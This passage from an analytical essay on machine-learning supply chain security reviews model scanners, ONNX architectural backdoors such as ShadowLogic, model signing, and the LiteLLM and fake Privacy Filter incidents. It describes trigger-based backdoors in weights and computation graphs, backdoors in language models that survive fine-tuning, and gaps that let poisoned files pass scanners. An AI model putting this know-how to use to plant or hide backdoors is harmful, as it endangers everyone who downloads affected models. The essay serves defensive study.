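The last two columns count only the models that each scanner could scan, which makes ModelScan look better than it is. It passed seven malicious models as safe and, judging by the percentages, failed to scan nine more, so it caught 76 of the 92. Fickling's miss rate is low because it flags almost everything. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed none of the malicious models it scanned, but JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) reported three critical flaws that would let attackers bypass it.

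False alarms are common because harmless models often use the same functions as attacks. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their collection that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe" and found no malicious behavior. To avoid these false alarms, DITTO traces what a file would do with each risky function and uses a language model to judge whether that looks like normal loading. DITTO did best on this test, which its own developers designed, but the result depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious models.

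A restricted loader, such as the one included in PyTorch, avoids this judgment by refusing to run any function that isn't on an approved list. It also blocks some harmless models. PickleBall, another restricted loader, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

Scanners are also unreliable on other formats. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test files to Hugging Face with the company's permission. The site gave an "Unsafe" label to a Lambda layer that did nothing, but labeled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format.

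Most of these tools search for code that could harm the computer, but the book's bird layer opens no files and runs no commands. A scanner that flags every Lambda layer would catch it, but would also flag all the harmless ones. No search for suspicious code will find a backdoor in the weights, and Gilkarov and Dubin note that Hugging Face's pickle and antivirus scans do not detect attacks on weights.

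### Backdoors without Python code

The safetensors format, which Sotiropoulos mentions as an alternative to pickle, stores data such as weights but no instructions, so an attacker has nowhere to put a command or a Lambda function. The user must still get the code that defines the layers from another source, and that code may be malicious. A safetensors file can also contain backdoored weights.

ONNX, another format, stores the weights together with a computation graph, which lists the model's operations in order. It allows only a limited set of operations, and Digregorio and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could use them to run arbitrary code. But an attacker doesn't need arbitrary code to build a backdoor. The book's bird layer only compares some pixel values and chooses between two answers, and a computation graph can include both operations.

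HiddenLayer, an AI security company, calls its version of this attack ShadowLogic. In a conference abstract, HiddenLayer researcher Janus (2025) contrasted it with attacks that inject "easily detectable Python code" to compromise the computer. ShadowLogic instead manipulates the model's behavior and leaves much less for a scanner to find.

Such a backdoor is also hard to remove by retraining, because fine-tuning changes the weights but normally leaves the graph unchanged. *ShadowLogic* (2025), a paper on using the technique against language models, cites work by Ring and Divyanshu showing that these backdoors can survive fine-tuning. A survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), says that cleaning the data or resetting the weights is not enough to remove them either.

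The architecture comparison that Sotiropoulos recommends is more useful here, because the extra operations are in the file. A company that trained the model can compare the model's graph with an approved one, but someone who downloaded it may have nothing to compare it with. *ShadowLogic* notes that ONNX Runtime, the program that runs these files, has no built-in integrity check.

### Hashing and signing

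Sotiropoulos prefers hashing, signing and tracking to his detection scripts, which he calls "not a substitute" for them. A hash covers the whole file, so it reveals even a change to a single weight, which an architecture comparison would miss. But an attacker who can replace both the model and the recorded hash can hide the change. A digital signature makes this harder, because the attacker would also need the signer's private key.

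A valid signature, like a matching checksum, shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it. If an insider adds a malicious Lambda layer before the team signs the model, every later signature check will still succeed.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the first version of its model signing tool in April 2025. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, said in a 2026 podcast that the aim is a "chain of custody" from training to use. He mentioned interns who had sabotaged other interns' work by corrupting a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training, so that training resumed from the damaged copy. To detect this, the team would have had to sign each checkpoint and verify it before resuming, because a signature on the finished model would not have revealed the tampering.

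Adoption of model signing is still patchy. Maruseac said that NVIDIA now signs new models on its own hub, and that OpenSSF has been working with Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets and models, to sign models when users upload them and verify them on Kaggle's servers. This protects a model only from upload onward. Maruseac hopes that libraries such as PyTorch will eventually check signatures before loading models and block any that fail. For now, users must run the check themselves or trust the hub to do it.

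## Third-party packages, models and datasets, and the controls he recommends

Poisoning and model tampering are hardest for an attacker who has no access to the victim's systems. At the start of Chapter 6, *Supply Chain Attacks and Adversarial AI*, Sotiropoulos points out that the attack can happen outside those systems. Developers constantly bring in packages, pre-trained models and datasets made by others, so an attacker can tamper with one and wait for a victim to download it. He writes that an attacker "will find it less restrictive" to publish a poisoned dataset this way.

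The attacker usually can't choose who downloads the component or what the victim builds with it, but one upload can reach thousands of companies. A firewall is little help when a company's own staff download the file.

Sotiropoulos also argues that traditional supply chain risks increase with AI "because ML has access to live data". A fraud detection model has to learn from real transactions, whereas a web developer can usually test a checkout page with invented customers. A malicious package on a data scientist's machine may therefore have access to real customer records.

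### Packages

A Python project usually lists the packages it needs, and each of those may install others. Sotiropoulos starts with packages that contain known flaws, often because they are out of date, and mentions a data breach at OpenAI. He probably means the incident of March 2023, when a bug involving redis-py, an open-source package, accidentally showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations.

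Other packages are malicious from the start. In December 2022, attackers uploaded one called "torchtriton" to PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install packages. It imitated a real component of PyTorch and stole data from users' machines, according to *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research center GCSCC.

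Theft of this kind is ordinary malware, but Sotiropoulos adds in his chapter summary that a package can also help an attacker poison data or tamper with a model. Suppose ImRecS loads its training images with a package that an attacker controls. The package could add a cyan square to one airplane in ten and change its label to "bird" while passing the images to the training program. The files on disk would stay unchanged, so anyone who inspected them or checked their hashes would find nothing wrong.

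### Pre-trained models

Few teams train a large network from scratch. In transfer learning, a developer downloads a network that someone else trained on millions of pictures, keeps the early layers, which already recognize edges and shapes, and trains new final layers for their own task. This saves a lot of data and computing time.

The developer also keeps whatever else is in those early layers. If an attacker has trained them to react strongly to a cyan square, training the final layers on clean photographs won't change that. The developer could check every picture in their own dataset and still deploy a model with a backdoor. However, the new final layers may have different classes from the old ones, so a backdoor that used to produce the answer "bird" may now produce a mistake the attacker can't predict.

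In Chapter 16, Sotiropoulos says this matters for language models because of "an explosive growth" since 2023 in models that anyone can download. In 2023, most companies used models hosted by providers such as OpenAI and never handled the weights. He calls the downloadable models "open access" rather than "open source" because their developers have not released the source code.

A company that downloads a language model has to ask who made the copy, whether anyone altered it and what the loading code does. It also has fewer options than the ImRecS team, because very few companies can afford to retrain a large language model.

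### Public datasets

Sotiropoulos says data scientists depend on public and third-party datasets because models need large volumes of data, which are hard to produce. An attacker can alter such a dataset at its source or during distribution.

A dataset's checksum, like a model file's, reveals only changes made after the publisher calculated it, so it doesn't help against poisoning at the source. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) gives the same warning in guidance it issued with agencies from seven other countries, including Britain and the United States. The guidance also cites joint reporting that attackers are already poisoning training data, but describes no particular case.

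### From download to deployment

Sotiropoulos presents his defenses mainly in Chapters 6 and 18, and they form one pipeline. It starts with a list of approved packages and a private repository, an internal server that holds copies of them. Developers install from this server instead of PyPI.

Data scientists often install packages by typing a command into a notebook. Sotiropoulos points out in Chapter 3 that Trivy, the vulnerability scanner he recommends, misses these packages because it reads the project's written list. A private repository covers them too, if the company blocks direct access to PyPI.

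Models go through a similar process. In Chapter 18, Sotiropoulos uses a sample food application whose developers start from ResNet50, an image recognition network. His pipeline checks the downloaded model for malware and unsafe serialization, then records its hash. The company keeps approved models in a private repository.

The next step is record keeping. Provenance shows where a model or dataset came from, and lineage shows which data, code and earlier models produced a model. Data versioning saves each version of a dataset. Suppose the team learns in June that a photo collection it added in March was poisoned. It can use these records to find every model trained on that collection and go back to the February data. The records don't detect poisoning, but without them the team might have to retrain all its models.

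Sotiropoulos builds the working platform from two open-source tools. Jenkins automatically runs a fixed series of jobs, such as the scans and tests for each new model. MLflow logs training runs and keeps a registry of model versions, which lets a team require approval before deploying one. He wants both because, he says, MLOps tools such as MLflow are good for governance but have had less emphasis on security than the equivalent tools for ordinary software.

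The last step is a software bill of materials (SBOM) for the model, a machine-readable list of what went into it, with digitally signed statements about its test results.

| Step | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approved packages in a private repository | A misspelled package name, or a malicious version published that morning | A package that was already malicious when someone approved it |
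| Vulnerability scan | Packages with known flaws | Malware that nobody has reported yet |
| Model scan and recorded hash | Recognizable malicious code, or a file that someone swaps later | A backdoor already in the weights |
| Provenance check | A model or dataset from an unknown publisher | Poison from a trusted publisher |
| Data versioning and lineage | Unrecorded changes to training data | Poison in the first version |
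| Automated tests | A model that performs badly or fails a known attack | A backdoor with an untested trigger |
| Approval before deployment | One developer releasing an untested model | Anything absent from the records and tests |
| SBOM | Nothing directly, but it helps find affected systems | Components that nobody listed |

No step reliably detects a well-hidden backdoor in a model from a reputable source. Sotiropoulos admits that his pipeline is "nowhere near" as thorough as the testing of software packages, because vulnerability reporting and scanning for AI are "still in their infancy". A scanner can look up Pillow 9.2.0, an image package that ImRecS used, in a database of known flaws, but no comparably complete database of backdoored models exists. He hoped that new databases and a standard format for model SBOMs would change this.

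### The OWASP list and the UK guide

The same concerns appear in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025, where supply chain risks are third and data and model poisoning fourth. Sotiropoulos co-led the project, so the overlap is not independent support for his book. A large group wrote the list, so its wording can't be credited to him.

His role in the British guidance is clearer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote a voluntary code of practice and, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned him to explain how to implement it. He therefore wrote the worked examples for the government's requirements, although officials reviewed every draft.

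In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos applies the Code's requirements to four cases: a chatbot, a fraud detection model, a commercial language model and a small organization's open-access model. He is more specific here than in the book's general advice. For the chatbot, he suggests fixing critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and minor ones within 30. He also recommends using synthetic or anonymized data during development, which would reduce the risk from live data he worried about in Chapter 6.

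In one of his examples, a company finds a fraud detection model on a public site. The model raises fewer false alarms than any rival, but it has no documentation and its developer can't supply any. The book's pipeline would forbid using it, but Sotiropoulos would let the company do so if it writes down why, scans the file and tests the model against attacks. The company would then start with low-risk cases and hire former members of the development team to help with testing. Expecting their help seems optimistic, since the developer can't explain the model.

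Sotiropoulos also warns that SBOMs cover software libraries but not models or datasets. Until better tools exist, he advises companies to rely on MLOps records and checksums, and has the fraud detection company write its own bill of materials for the model.

The British government sent both documents to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of slides, describes his guide as the intended companion to the future standard. ETSI published the requirements as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It has since adopted them as a European Standard, EN 304 223, and published a companion guide, TR 104 128. DSIT (2025) promised to update the British versions to match.

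### The LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program use language models from many providers through one interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI. The code searched for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). PyPI blocked the versions after about 40 minutes.

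The attack began with Trivy, the scanner that Sotiropoulos recommends in Chapter 3. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko explain in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (2026) that attackers compromised Trivy by abusing one of its automated workflows on GitHub. Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe what happened next in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). LiteLLM's build pipeline did not pin Trivy to a particular version, and it ran a compromised one. The scanner shared an environment with every other step, including the one that published new releases. The malicious Trivy could therefore read the long-lasting publishing credentials stored there, and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM to PyPI.

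Several of Sotiropoulos's controls would have done little to protect LiteLLM's users. A vulnerability scan would have missed the compromised versions because nobody had reported them yet. A provenance check would have passed because it was the right package under the right account. The checksum on PyPI would have matched because the attackers had uploaded the file.

A private repository of approved packages would have worked much better, because a new version would have reached the company's developers only if someone had approved it within those 40 minutes. A similar control, pinned dependencies, protected LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of its server. People who installed the package during that period without specifying a version could have received the malware. Some may not have known they used LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it automatically.

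However, the private repository must not copy new releases automatically. Sotiropoulos recommends an internal "mirror" of package repositories in his UK guide, but a mirror that copied everything from PyPI as it appeared would have copied the malicious versions too, and might have kept them after PyPI deleted the originals.

Sotiropoulos's own example in Chapter 3 is also risky. When Trivy finds a flaw in Pillow 9.2.0, he fixes it by removing the version number so that the computer installs the latest release. That removes the known flaw, but every later installation may bring in a version the team hasn't checked. Pinning the first version that contains the fix would be safer. Dholakia and Jaff now pin their build tools and plan to wait before adopting new versions. Waiting can conflict with the 48-hour deadline for critical fixes, but even a one-day delay would have avoided the malicious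 LiteLLM releases.

The attack also shows the risk of having one pipeline coordinate everything. Sotiropoulos calls automated build pipelines "an ideal candidate" for this job and would prefer to control all the checks from one place, but anyone who takes over that place may be able to approve and publish whatever they like. He does ask for strict permissions and approvals on changes that pipelines make, and for separate development, testing and production environments. LiteLLM needed more separation than that, and is now moving its tests, security scans and releases into separate environments. It is also replacing its permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones.

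An SBOM would have helped with the cleanup. LiteLLM had to offer users scripts that searched their build records for the two bad versions. A company with an SBOM for every system could have searched its SBOMs instead. But an SBOM for LiteLLM itself might not have listed Trivy, since Trivy was a build tool and not part of the finished package.

OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) counts 434,000 affected software pipelines. Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* traces both the pipeline and organization figures to the security company CloudSEK, which describes them as reconstructed exposure, not proof that any particular organization was breached.

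### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. A Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter soon offered what looked like the same model. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the repository copied OpenAI's description word for word and reached Hugging Face's trending list.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that on May 7, researchers found that the repository included a script that downloaded and ran password-stealing malware on Windows. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads, but in an earlier version of the post HiddenLayer called that number "likely artificially inflated". Hugging Face has since disabled the repository.

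A provenance check would have been enough here if it had covered the account name, which was Open-OSS rather than OpenAI. Checking only the documentation would not have been enough. Sotiropoulos advises companies to keep a model's card, the page that describes it, in its provenance record, but this card was a nearly exact copy of the real one. The download count would have been just as misleading.

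A curated list would also have worked if someone had approved the exact repository and not just the name "Privacy Filter". Scanning the model file might have found nothing, since the malware came through a separate script. A general malware scan of the whole repository would have been more likely to find it. Recording a hash at intake would have ensured that everyone in the company received the same files, but it wouldn't have detected the malware in them.

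Both incidents support Sotiropoulos's advice to control what enters a company, but they test only part of his pipeline. The attackers wanted passwords, and neither account describes a poisoned dataset or a backdoor in a model's weights. The incidents are therefore no evidence that provenance records, robustness tests or model SBOMs would stop an attack on what a model has learned.

### Advice from Australia and Oxford

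The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends many of the same controls, including a registry of approved models, provenance records and bills of materials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre endorsed the Australian guidance and had also reviewed Sotiropoulos's guide, so the two sets of recommendations are not entirely independent.

The Australian guidance is more cautious about incoming data. It tells organizations to keep external datasets on isolated systems until they pass automated tests. It also suggests training several models on different data and investigating when their outputs differ. If one model labels an airplane as a bird and two others don't, the first may have a backdoor. Comparing models could expose a trigger that nobody thought to test, but only if the trigger appears in an input and the other models don't share the backdoor. It also requires several times as much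 training.

The Australian agency advises users to assess a security tool's reputation and effectiveness before relying on it. That wouldn't have protected LiteLLM, because Trivy had a good reputation until attackers took it over. The agency's advice to give software only the permissions it needs is more useful, since a scanner doesn't need publishing credentials.

Plexal and GCSCC are more concerned with whether companies know what they depend on. In their workshop survey of 18 people from 13 organizations, 78% said their organization had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much, but the problem is serious for Sotiropoulos's pipeline, which requires a company to list its components and record where they came from. A company that rents a model through an online service may not know what data the provider used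 or when the provider changes the model. Plexal and GCSCC recommend bills of materials for AI systems and also want clearer rules about which company in the chain is responsible for security.
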